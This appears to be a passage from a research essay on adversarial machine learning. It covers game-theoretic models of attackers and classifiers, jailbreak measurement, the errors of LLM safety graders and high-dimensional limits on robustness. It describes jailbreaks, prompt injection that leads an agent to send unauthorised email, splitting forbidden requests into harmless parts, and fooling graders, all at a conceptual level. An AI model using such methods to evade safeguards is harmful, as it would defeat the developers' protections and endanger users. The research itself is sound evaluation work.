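Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The suitcase game has one, in which both players randomise with the odds just derived. The circle rules out an equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single move.

Dalvi and colleagues proved that their spam game always has an equilibrium if each change to an email either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the general case open and doubted that anyone could compute an equilibrium for it. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible emails and 2^(2ⁿ) ways to sort them into spam and non-spam, so five features allow more than four billion filters. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same title as theirs, also calls the computation overly complex for such general games.

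Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, asked whether a classifier and an attacker can be in equilibrium when neither randomises. The answer depends on whether the attacker is penalised for altering inputs. Suppose that each input is a number, that the two classes form matching bell curves centred on 1 and −1, and that the classifier outputs +1 above 0 and −1 below it. If the attacker can move each input by up to 0.15 without penalty, it can move every input 0.15 towards the other class. The bell curves are then centred on 0.85 and −0.85, so 0 is still the best threshold. This is an equilibrium, but Pinot and colleagues call it trivial because the attacker alters even inputs that the classifier will still label correctly.

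Now suppose the attacker incurs a small penalty for each input it alters. It will move only the inputs within 0.15 of the threshold, and only just across it. As a result, the strip from 0 to 0.15 contains only inputs of class −1, and the strip from −0.15 to 0 only inputs of class +1. The classifier's best response is to swap the labels of the two strips, which classifies every altered input correctly again. The old attack then achieves nothing, so the attacker will choose another. Pinot and colleagues proved that this always happens, whether the penalty is for each altered input or for the distance moved, so there is no equilibrium without randomisation.

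They conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence, but the theorem does not rule out a best classifier to deploy. In the suitcase game, rule 2 is the best single rule to commit to, even though rule 1 does better against disguise B. Without an equilibrium, whichever classifier the builder deploys, another would have done better against some attack, but a builder who must move first may have to accept that.

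Pinot and colleagues proved that randomising can improve on any deterministic classifier. Their method finds the best attack on the classifier, then a second classifier that responds best to that attack, and chooses between the two classifiers at random. With suitable odds, the mixture has a lower risk under attack than the original classifier alone. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a mixture that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network 20% of the time. Its accuracy under an L∞ attack was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

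The 55% is probably too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first is as robust as the single network in the comparison, it would be right on 42% of the pictures. Even if the second network were right on all of them, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. So the experiment seems to have used a weaker attack than this one. Pinot and colleagues note that several earlier defences built from groups of networks had failed once attackers adapted to them. The theorem still holds, but the size of the benefit in practice is much less certain.

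They also left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) starts from an example much like the suitcase game. Half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to class −1. The other half belong to class +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The classifier can use either of two rules. One outputs +1 only for inputs below −1/2, and the other only for inputs above 1/2.

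| What each side does | Share of inputs misclassified |
|---|---|
| The classifier commits to one rule, and the attacker knows it | 1 |
| Both sides randomise | 3/4 |
| The attacker always moves inputs from 0 to 1, and the classifier knows it | 1/2 |

An attacker who knows the rule can move the inputs at 0 to the side where the classifier will output +1. If the classifier tosses a coin, the attacker can only guess the side and will be right half the time. The inputs of class +1 are beyond help, because the attacker moves them to 0, where both rules output −1. (The example depends on allowing only these two rules. A classifier that always output −1 would be wrong on only half of the inputs, whatever the attacker did.)

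Meunier and colleagues then proved that, under mild conditions on the loss, the order of play does not matter when both sides can randomise. The lowest risk the classifier can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee. The equilibrium is in general approximate, because the classifier may only be able to get arbitrarily close to this value. The theorem does not guarantee that the risk at equilibrium is low. They also showed that randomising gives an attacker no extra power against a fixed classifier, because an attacker who knows the classifier needs only one perturbation for each input. Randomising helps the attacker when the classifier can still respond.

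### Attacks on classifiers the attacker has never seen

The smuggler's mixture succeeds with probability 1/3 against either rule, so a smuggler can use it without knowing the officer's choice. Bose and colleagues look for attacks that would likewise transfer to any classifier of a certain type. They train a generator of perturbations against a stand-in classifier, while the stand-in learns to label the generator's output correctly. At equilibrium, the generator's attacks work as well as any could against whichever classifier of that type is hardest to fool.

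For linear classifiers, the best generator moves the averages of the two classes towards each other, which harms every classifier that relies on the difference between them. The general proof assumes that mixing any two classifiers of a given type produces another of the same type. Neural networks of a fixed design don't satisfy this assumption, so the theory can guide attacks on them but doesn't guarantee the result. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks' average relative improvement over earlier transfer methods was 29.9% against undefended networks and 47.2% against defended ones.

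The smuggler's mixture succeeds one time in three, but a smuggler who knew the rule would succeed at least half the time. Pinot and colleagues proved more generally that, in their game without randomisation, an attack designed to work against every classifier is never as good as one designed for the classifier at hand.

### Training that goes in circles

An equilibrium is of little use to builders if their training method never finds it. Dalvi and colleagues let their spammer and filter respond to each other for many rounds, with the spammer only adding words. The two never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average score alternated between two values. The spammer padded advertisements with the words the filter scored as most innocent. The next filter, trained on the padded spam, no longer scored those words as innocent, so the spammer switched to others. Once the first words had disappeared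 from spam, the following filter scored them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that adversarial training can behave in the same way, even for a linear classifier. The earlier example shows why. The feature averages 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.25. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers it by 0.25 in class +1 and raises it by 0.25 in class −1. The averages are now −0.15 and 0.15, so a classifier fitted to the altered data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original data the other way, which makes the averages 0.35 and −0.35, and the weight becomes positive again. With enough weak features like this one, the classifier as a whole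 never settles.

This game has an equilibrium without randomisation, in which the classifier ignores every such feature. That doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, because here the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs and does so even when the label won't change. Builders can find the robust classifier by including the worst-case perturbation in the loss they minimise, as in the formula for linear classifiers above. That method accounts for how the attacker would respond to each possible weight, whereas the alternating method fits the classifier only to the last attack.

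The proof assumes that each side responds fully in every round. Training adjusts deep networks in small steps, so their swings may be smaller.

### When the attacker maximises the wrong quantity

Robey and colleagues find a different fault in the usual formula. The builder wants few errors, but each prediction is either right or wrong, so the count of errors has no useful gradient. Programs therefore use a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This substitution is safe for the builder because the loss, suitably scaled, is never less than the number of errors, so making the loss small also keeps the errors few.

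The attacker has no such assurance, because a large loss does not always mean the network has made an error. Suppose a network has ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two altered pictures.

| | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Loss | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | No |
| Second picture | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | Yes |

An attack that maximises the loss will choose the first picture, on which the network is very unsure but still right. Training against such attacks prepares the network for pictures that don't fool it, and testing with these attacks makes the network look more robust than it is.

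Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the network errs. In the example it is −0.01 for the first picture and 0.02 for the second, so the attacker chooses the second. The builder still minimises the cross-entropy. The attacker and the builder now optimise different functions, so Robey and colleagues call the game non-zero-sum. They acknowledge that the underlying interests are still directly opposed, since the attacker wants errors and the builder wants to avoid them.

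Their experiments give the argument modest support. An ordinary adversarially trained network correctly classified 46.74% of CIFAR-10 pictures under a standard attack at its best point in training, but only 39.90% by the end, a decline known as robust overfitting. A network trained by one version of the new method scored 45.67% at its best and 45.39% at the end. Against another attack, the two networks' best scores were almost the same, 44.36% and 44.32%. The main benefit of the method is therefore that the builder no longer has to stop training at the right moment. When used to test finished networks, the new attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading defences, with far fewer steps. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the case against the zero-sum form in the same terms.

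### Attackers who can stay at home

Another reason the zero-sum model fits many real attackers badly is that they have expenses and can decide not to attack. Changing the loss function won't fix this. The minimax formula has the attacker alter every input. For a self-driving car, as Pinot and colleagues remark, this would mean altering every image the camera might receive on any trip.

Suppose a successful trip is worth 1 to the smuggler and either disguise costs 0.4. If the officer commits to rule 2, disguise B earns an average of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the smuggler travels. If the officer randomises with the odds derived above, either disguise succeeds a third of the time and loses money on average, so the smuggler stays at home. The success rate therefore drops from 1/3 to 0, although neither rule has become better at spotting disguises.

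Costs also mean that the smuggler's loss is no longer the officer's gain. Let disguise A cost 0.7 and disguise B cost 0.1, and suppose the officer must first commit to a single rule. Under rule 1 the smuggler uses A and makes a profit of 0.3, and under rule 2 the smuggler uses B and makes 0.4. An officer who treated the game as zero-sum and tried to minimise the smuggler's profit would choose rule 1, and every suitcase would get through. Rule 2 leaves the smuggler better off but stops half of the suitcases. If the two chose at the same time, treating the game as zero-sum would do no harm, because the officer's choice could not affect which disguise the smuggler paid for.

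The classifier can also lose without the attacker gaining. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the filter was penalised by up to 1,000 for blocking a legitimate email, which gained the spammer nothing. Brückner and colleagues allow for this by giving each side a cost function that need not be the opposite of the other's. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) also allows for it, and finds that the classifiers used at equilibrium depend on what the attacker wants. Builders who choose a type of classifier before asking who will attack it, and why, may therefore exclude the best ones. In most cases of the 2016 model, the players randomise in every sensible equilibrium.

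Analyzing a single round can also make the classifier look better than it is. If nobody arrests the smuggler after a failure, and disguises are easy to make, the smuggler can keep trying. At a success rate of 1/3, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Spammers are in this position, since they lose very little when an email is blocked.

The game also leaves out anything the attacker could do instead of fooling the classifier, such as knocking over a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues regard the existence of an easier alternative as a sign that the game may leave out something important about the system's security. For example, a smuggler who finds the customs desk too risky might post the goods instead, and they would still arrive even though the customs officer had a perfect record.

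## What counts as deceiving a language model?

Anyone can tell whether a spammer got an email past a filter or a smuggler got past a customs officer. Attacks on language models are harder to judge. A language model writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt, and two people can read the same reply and disagree about whether the attacker succeeded.

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce the forbidden content anyway. A jailbreak deceives the model, in the sense used so far, only if the model makes an error that a trusted judge would have avoided and somebody wrote the prompt to cause that error.

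### A policy instead of a label

Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework helper built on a language model, with the rule "Explain the work, but don't do it for the pupil." A pupil with an essay due asks for a sample paragraph on why Macbeth kills Duncan, "so that I can see how it's done", and the model writes a good one. One teacher thinks this broke the rule, because the pupil can copy the paragraph into the essay. Another thinks it was fine, because teachers hand out sample paragraphs all the time. Unlike people who disagree about what a picture shows, the teachers agree about what the paragraph contains but disagree about whether the model should have written it.

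Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the standard as a function s(R; P), which equals 1 if the response R to the prompt P is undesirable and 0 if it isn't. When a company's policy governs the model, they suggest thinking of s as an expert's ruling on whether R violates the policy. So s plays the same role for text as the ground truth g did for pictures. Researchers can rarely consult such an expert, and many never state a criterion. Even a precise criterion can be a poor definition of harm, such as whether a response contains the word "hibiscus".

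Without a stated criterion, experimenters can count responses as errors even when they violate no policy. A model that answers an acceptable question has made no error, so it hasn't been deceived. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 "harmful" prompts, each meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, and reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts, they found that many, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, didn't seem to violate the policies. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

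Some developers publish detailed specifications of how their models should behave, but these leave room for disagreement too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models checked the same 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The researchers attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the specification, not to oversights. In *SpecEval* (2025), two models' scores for adherence to the same specification could differ by more than 0.09, and two of the three models slightly favoured their own developer's outputs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that four models' judgments changed about as much after cosmetic rewrites of a policy as after real changes to it, though these were mostly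 small, cheap models.

Policies also differ between developers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that some benchmarks treat copying protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model may copy a passage when nobody is attacking it. Its developer doesn't consider this an error, so a low score on the benchmark reflects a design choice.

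### Nothing to stay close to

Researchers limit changes to a picture so that its original label stays correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* (first circulated as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*) why jailbreaks have no comparable limit. Harmful content is forbidden whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original input whose meaning must be preserved and may submit anything.

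A language model always has an acceptable response, even to meaningless text, because it can ask what the user meant, whereas a digit classifier shown static has no correct digit to choose. Some attacks include strings of characters that mean nothing to people. If the model responds to such an attack with content that its policy forbids, it has made an error that a person who knew the policy would not have made.

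Harder cases still require the trusted judge. An attacker can split a forbidden request into several questions that are harmless one at a time. A person who saw only one of them would answer it too, so the model isn't deceived on any single question. Any error lies in the answers taken together, so a fair comparison would show the judge all the questions. Rando and colleagues mention another case, in which a prompt asks the model to repeat harmful text supplied in the prompt. Repeating it breaks a policy that forbids the words, but probably not one that forbids giving people dangerous help, because the attacker already had the text.

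A language model's output is also usually partly random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of forbidden requests that an attack gets the model to fulfil, and it depends heavily on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method had scored 89% and another 31%. The first method could pick from 392 responses to each request, while the second had one. If a model complies with a request once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

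They then sent Chu and colleagues' prompts to one model unaltered, 50 times each. Their grader judged that 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In the original study, which used a different grader, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%. So repeating an unaltered prompt may work nearly as well as the best jailbreak method. But some of these prompts violated no policy, so neither figure is a good measure of how often anyone deceived the model.

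### Are the problems too vague?

Rando and colleagues think that research on attacks has moved from a hard problem to several harder ones. The earlier work, on small changes to pictures, had a clear goal, limit and score. After a decade that problem remains largely unsolved, and many published tests of defences were not rigorous. Work on language models lacks the clear goal and limit, and its score depends on somebody's opinion of what is harmful.

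Searching for attacks is also harder with language models. Attackers can't simply follow a gradient as they do with pictures, because words have no in-between values and "harm" has no loss function. Programs therefore maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the response begins by agreeing to help, but people still find better attacks. With pictures, researchers could check an experiment by removing the budget, since an unlimited attacker should defeat any defence. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often fail even against undefended ones. A defence may therefore withstand automated attacks even if it does little to stop attackers.

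Builders cannot prove that a defence works when nobody has formally stated what it should prevent. Testing it by experiment can be circular, because researchers commonly use a second language model to judge which responses are harmful. If the defence filters responses with a similar model, it will block whatever the second model would have flagged. It can then score almost perfectly while letting through everything that both models miss. When the target is a commercial model that its developer updates without notice, other researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

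One of their own case studies, prompt injection, seems to be a partial exception. An attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that a model will read while working for somebody else. The attacker can still write anything, and strong attacks are still hard to find, but people can check a log to see whether an attack succeeded, for example whether the model sent an email that its user never authorised. This suggests that the vagueness comes more from using harm as the standard than from language models themselves.

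Schwinn and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions independently, want researchers to choose objectives they can measure. They start from a general formula for robustness:

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

C(x) is the set of permitted changes to the input x, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. Attacks give a lower bound on δ*, and proofs give an upper bound. This is the prediction-change definition with a distance in place of a yes-or-no comparison, so it also favours a model that never changes its answer. Text is harder to handle because no standard distance captures meaning. For example, two refusals may mean the same thing but share hardly any words.

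Some researchers propose two kinds of simpler test. One uses a narrow harm that a program can recognise reliably, such as whether a model uses slurs when told to. The other uses a model trained to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden text, so the experimenter knows that a successful input exists and anyone can see whether the key has appeared. They also propose reporting different harms separately, so that a model's score for copying text isn't mixed with its score for toxic language.

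### The case for studying real harms

The history of the small-perturbation problem is a good reason to doubt this advice. A decade of work on this well-defined problem has not solved it, and has given little protection against actual criminals, since real attackers rarely seem to need such small changes. Schwinn and colleagues themselves note that people found simple ways to reword a refused request that got past most leading language models. Automated attacks had not revealed this weakness, and a researcher who studied only hidden keys would have had no reason to look for it.

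Companies also protect real systems by filtering prompts and responses and watching for suspicious users, so an attack on the model alone may reveal little about the product's security. These filters have worked better than detectors for altered images did, because harmful text usually has a recognisable meaning. Defending a language model may even be easier in one respect, because certain instructions should never appear in its responses, whereas an image classifier must give the answer "cat" for some images and avoid it for all others.

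Rando and colleagues reply that the same instructions can take many forms, and that image detectors also looked promising until attackers adapted to them. But they accept that showing a model can produce harmful content is valuable even if nobody can quantify the harm. I think that concession settles much of the dispute. One clear example is enough to show that an attacker can deceive a model, preferably one where the danger is real. To say that one model is safer than another, researchers need to know how often attackers deceive each one, which requires grading thousands of responses consistently.

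### How graders decide

Early studies often used a program that searched each response for standard refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if it found none, even if the response was nonsense. People can judge responses more accurately, but they are slow, and most can't tell whether technical instructions would work. Researchers now mostly give the request and the response to a language model to grade, using either a general model with written criteria or one trained for grading.

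These methods don't all measure the same thing. The grader in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* scores how much useful information a response gives. Earlier methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with both this grader and human judgement, because jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as more compliant. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. A willing but useless answer is an error if the policy forbids any attempt to help, but may not be if the policy forbids only useful help.

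The homework helper shows how this can change a success rate. Suppose 100 pupils try to get one version of the model to write their essays, and then try again with a new version. A strict grader counts even sample paragraphs as violations, while a lenient one counts only complete essays.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 50 |
| Sample paragraphs | 30 | 45 |
| Complete essays | 10 | 5 |
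| Success rate, strict grader | 40% | 50% |
| Success rate, lenient grader | 10% | 5% |

The new version is easier to deceive according to the strict grader, but the lenient grader finds that attacks succeed half as often as before. More testing wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the school hasn't decided what its rule means.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found a larger spread with real responses. Eight models graded the same 900 responses as refusing, evasive, compliant or gibberish. The share they labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, though without the three small models the highest share was only about twice the lowest. On a second set of 900, one small model labelled no responses compliant, yet it agreed with the study's reference grader 78.0% of the time because most of the responses were plain refusals. The small models tended to label compliant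 answers evasive. Bin Safi suspects that they were reacting to style, since the criteria listed fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion and several attacks use those styles. The study didn't test this directly.

Decisions about the grading criteria also affected the results. Some responses explained how to protect card data when the request was about stealing it. Counting these as evasive instead of as refusals raised one grader's share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. With two further decisions, the total rise was 16.3 points, from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share of compliant responses barely changed. A study that counts every non-refusal as a success would have reported that the model was much more vulnerable to attack, based on the same responses.

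### Checking the graders against people

Even with an agreed criterion, a grader makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and u the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. On average,

measured rate = t·α + u·(1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the grader marks 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes for the first model, that model's measured rate is 60%. If it marks 76% and 16% as successes for the second, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the grader makes different mistakes on its responses. Such mistakes can affect real comparisons. In a 2025 joint evaluation with Anthropic, OpenAI found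 that Anthropic's Claude models matched its own o3 in one jailbreak scenario after accounting for the automated grader's errors.

Several recent studies compare graders with human labels, but they chose their responses very differently. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, used a balanced sample from a public test set. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) sampled evenly from ten languages and three models. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead favoured responses on which automated graders disagreed, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) mostly used responses on which its grader had given conflicting verdicts or no verdict. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that one grader had already flagged as harmful.

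| Study | Responses labelled by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 | Four graders matched the human majority on 70% to 93% |
| *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation* | 300 | People called 136 unsafe, GPT-4o called 150 unsafe |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | 240, of which 132 were clear-cut | GPT-4o matched people on 103 of the 132 (78%) |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | 618 | 85% of flagged responses were real successes; the grader flagged 69% of all real successes |
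| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642 | Four graders averaged 57% accuracy (53% in one caption) |

The choice of responses probably explains much of the spread. For the 300 multilingual responses, the study reports only totals, which look reassuring but don't show whether people and GPT-4o flagged the same responses. The 57%, which looks alarming, comes from responses that one grader had already judged harmful, so the easy refusals were missing. For its main comparison, the study balanced harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would have scored 50%.

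The paper's more useful finding is that people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful, though it prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people considered harmful, the attack that had looked best in one comparison came last. That attack generates many responses and keeps the one most likely to be graded harmful, which makes it more likely to keep a harmless response that the grader wrongly flags. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, an attack that generates 50 harmless responses has a 64% chance of at least one false success.

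This correction can only lower a success rate, because nobody labelled the responses that the first grader had passed as safe. Studies that did check such responses found successes that the grader had missed. The annotator in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* counted 494 successes where the automated labels had 402. In two small samples of Bin Safi's responses, of 99 and 89, human labels implied compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% from the reference grader's labels. Automated success rates can therefore be too high or too low.

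Human labels are also imperfect. In Bin Safi's study, two people agreed on 85.0% of one sample they both labeled and 78.9% of another. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two raters discussed every disagreement and still left 108 of the 240 responses without a clear label, mostly because of partial compliance. Some of what these studies count as grader error is therefore disagreement about s.

### Deceiving the grader

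A grader assigns labels to responses, so it is a classifier that an attacker can deceive. Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories without changing how harmful they were, and a human annotator gave them the same labels. One grader missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% of the rewritten ones. These were ordinary errors, since nobody had designed the style to mislead the grader. But when the researchers deliberately added material to the responses, the grader that had been the most accurate missed every harmful one. A person could still see the harm, so this meets all the conditions for deception.

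Graders can err in the opposite direction when an attack program uses their scores to guide its search. The program may find responses that the grader flags but that contain nothing harmful. It has then deceived the grader, not the language model, but the attack still counts as a success against the model in the published results.

Adding more graders is of limited help. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between the verdicts of different graders, so researchers can at least tell that something is wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some kinds of request, graders nearly all agreed with each other but disagreed with people. It recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is, though a person still has to read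 them to find out which.

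## Does every complex classifier have inputs that deceive it?

Attackers have deceived spam filters, image networks, language models and the models that grade them. It is natural to suspect that they could deceive any complex system that sorts inputs into classes. But this suspicion combines three claims:

1. Every imperfect classifier gets some inputs wrong.
2. Most ordinary inputs lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong.
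3. An attacker can find such an input at an acceptable cost.

Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs is right about every possible picture except one. Each picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures. The first claim is true of this classifier, but hardly any photograph lies near the misclassified picture, and an attacker who had to guess would never find it. The third claim can also be true without the second, since a thief could unlock a phone by showing it static that isn't close to any photograph.

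### What follows from imperfection alone

Meng and Chen's conclusion that every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples is almost a restatement of what "imperfect" means. A classifier that doesn't always agree with the judge must disagree somewhere, and an attacker who may submit anything can submit that input. (Their formal definition leaves a small gap, because it ignores errors on naturally occurring inputs, and a classifier might err only on those.)

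They also make a stronger claim, that every classifier has a non-negligible number of adversarial examples. They base this on the lack of evidence that anyone will soon build a classifier that agrees with people on almost all unnatural inputs. That is a reasonable forecast, but not a proof. They admit they don't know whether there are classifiers whose adversarial examples are hard to find even for an attacker who knows every parameter.

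Some classifiers are perfect. For example, a program that tests whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor makes no errors, whatever number an attacker picks. Nobody has such a rule for photographs or spam, so classifiers for these compute a score that usually agrees with the right answer. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples to what happens when someone optimises such a score, and call these examples an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target.

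Suppose an inspector rates a school as good if at least 90% of its exam candidates pass. This may work well until schools find out about the rule and enter only their strongest pupils. The inspector's rule is simple and wasn't learned from data, so the problem isn't confined to neural networks.

Like the schools, an attacker looks for cases in which the score doesn't match the truth. But Goodhart's law is a generalisation from experience, and it doesn't predict how far the attacker must look or how much effort the search will take.

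### How rare errors can be close to everything

The second claim is surprising for an accurate classifier, because a small number of errors would have to lie close to almost every input. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*) studied this in a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. The points in one class lie at distance 1 from the centre and those in the other at 1.3, so each class forms a sphere. The distance determines the correct class, so nobody has to judge it.

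They trained a network on 50 million points and saw no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so its true class could not change. The attack started from random points on the inner sphere and found errors an average of 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows where such errors can come from. It computes the score

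α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "inner" if the score is below 1. The z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and the α's are weights that the network learns. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the α's. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1.

After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so weights that are too high and too low average out. An attacker shifts the length towards coordinates whose weights are above 1 until the score passes 1.

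With 50 million training points, all 500 weights were in the right range. This network has no adversarial examples on the two spheres, so the second claim is not true of every trained classifier.

For classifiers that do make errors, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far the errors can be from the other points, whatever the classifier's design. The distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole of the sphere. But in 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever pole one picks, a phenomenon mathematicians call concentration of measure. A cap that contains 1% of the surface must therefore extend almost to the equator, which brings it close to nearly every other point.

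### The Gaussian case

The arithmetic is easiest when each number in the input independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose an input has 3,072 such numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong.

This time, the errors are farthest from the other inputs when they all lie beyond a flat boundary. We can choose the axes so that the errors are the inputs whose first coordinate is above 2.33, since 1% of a bell curve lies above that value. Half of all inputs have a first coordinate above 0, so each of these can become an error by moving at most 2.33. Any other arrangement of the errors puts at least as many inputs within that distance.

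A typical input has length √3072, or about 55, so the move of 2.33 is about 4% of its length. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each number changes by about 0.04, although the numbers ordinarily vary by about 1. The distance stays at 2.33 as the number of dimensions grows, while the typical length increases.

| Numbers in the input | Typical length | 2.33 as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|
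| 1 | 1 | 233% |
| 100 | 10 | 23% |
| 3,072 | 55 | 4.2% |
| 150,528 (a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels) | 388 | 0.6% |

The distance grows only slowly as accuracy improves. It rises to 3.72 when the error rate falls from 1% to one in 10,000, and to 4.75 when the error rate falls to one in a million.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended this reasoning to every concentrated space, where nearly all points lie near any set that contains at least half of the probability. If more than half of the inputs were far from every error, then by concentration nearly all inputs, including some errors, would lie near one of those inputs, which is a contradiction. So at least half of the inputs are near an error, and applying concentration again to this half shows that nearly all inputs are. In the Gaussian example, each use of concentration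 adds a distance of 2.33, so 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an error.

The result also applies to inputs made of independent parts, such as the yes-or-no features of a simple email filter. If a filter used 10,000 independent features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and misclassified 1% of inputs, an attacker could cause an error on at least half of all inputs by changing fewer than 120 features in each.

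### When the right answer changes too

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that doesn't require the classifier to make any errors. It concerns the cube of all possible pictures whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. For a random picture of that class, the probability that the classifier already mislabels it, or would give it another label after some change of L2 size at most ε, is at least

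1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class in the cube. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, and higher if the pictures are concentrated in parts of it.

Suppose the task is to decide whether random static is lighter or darker than mid-grey on average. Each class fills half of the cube, so U is 2, and for ε = 1 the formula gives 99.94%. Turning a single black pixel white is a larger change than that. A program that adds up the values can do this task perfectly, but the theorem still applies to it, because the average of so many random values is almost always very close to mid-grey. A faint brightening can therefore move dark static into the lighter class. The program then correctly outputs "lighter", so the change has not deceived it.

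The review *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates the proofs by how they define an adversarial example. It classes Shafahi and colleagues' theorem as a prediction-change result and treats error-region results as a separate line of work. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem uses the error-region definition, but it assumes that the classifier already makes errors.

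### Do these results apply to photographs?

Unlike in static, neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so the photographs of a class occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. For example, if each value could use only half of its range, the class would fill at most 1/2^3072 of the cube, and U would be at least 2^3072. The formula would then give no guarantee for ε below about 18, whereas RobustBench's L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

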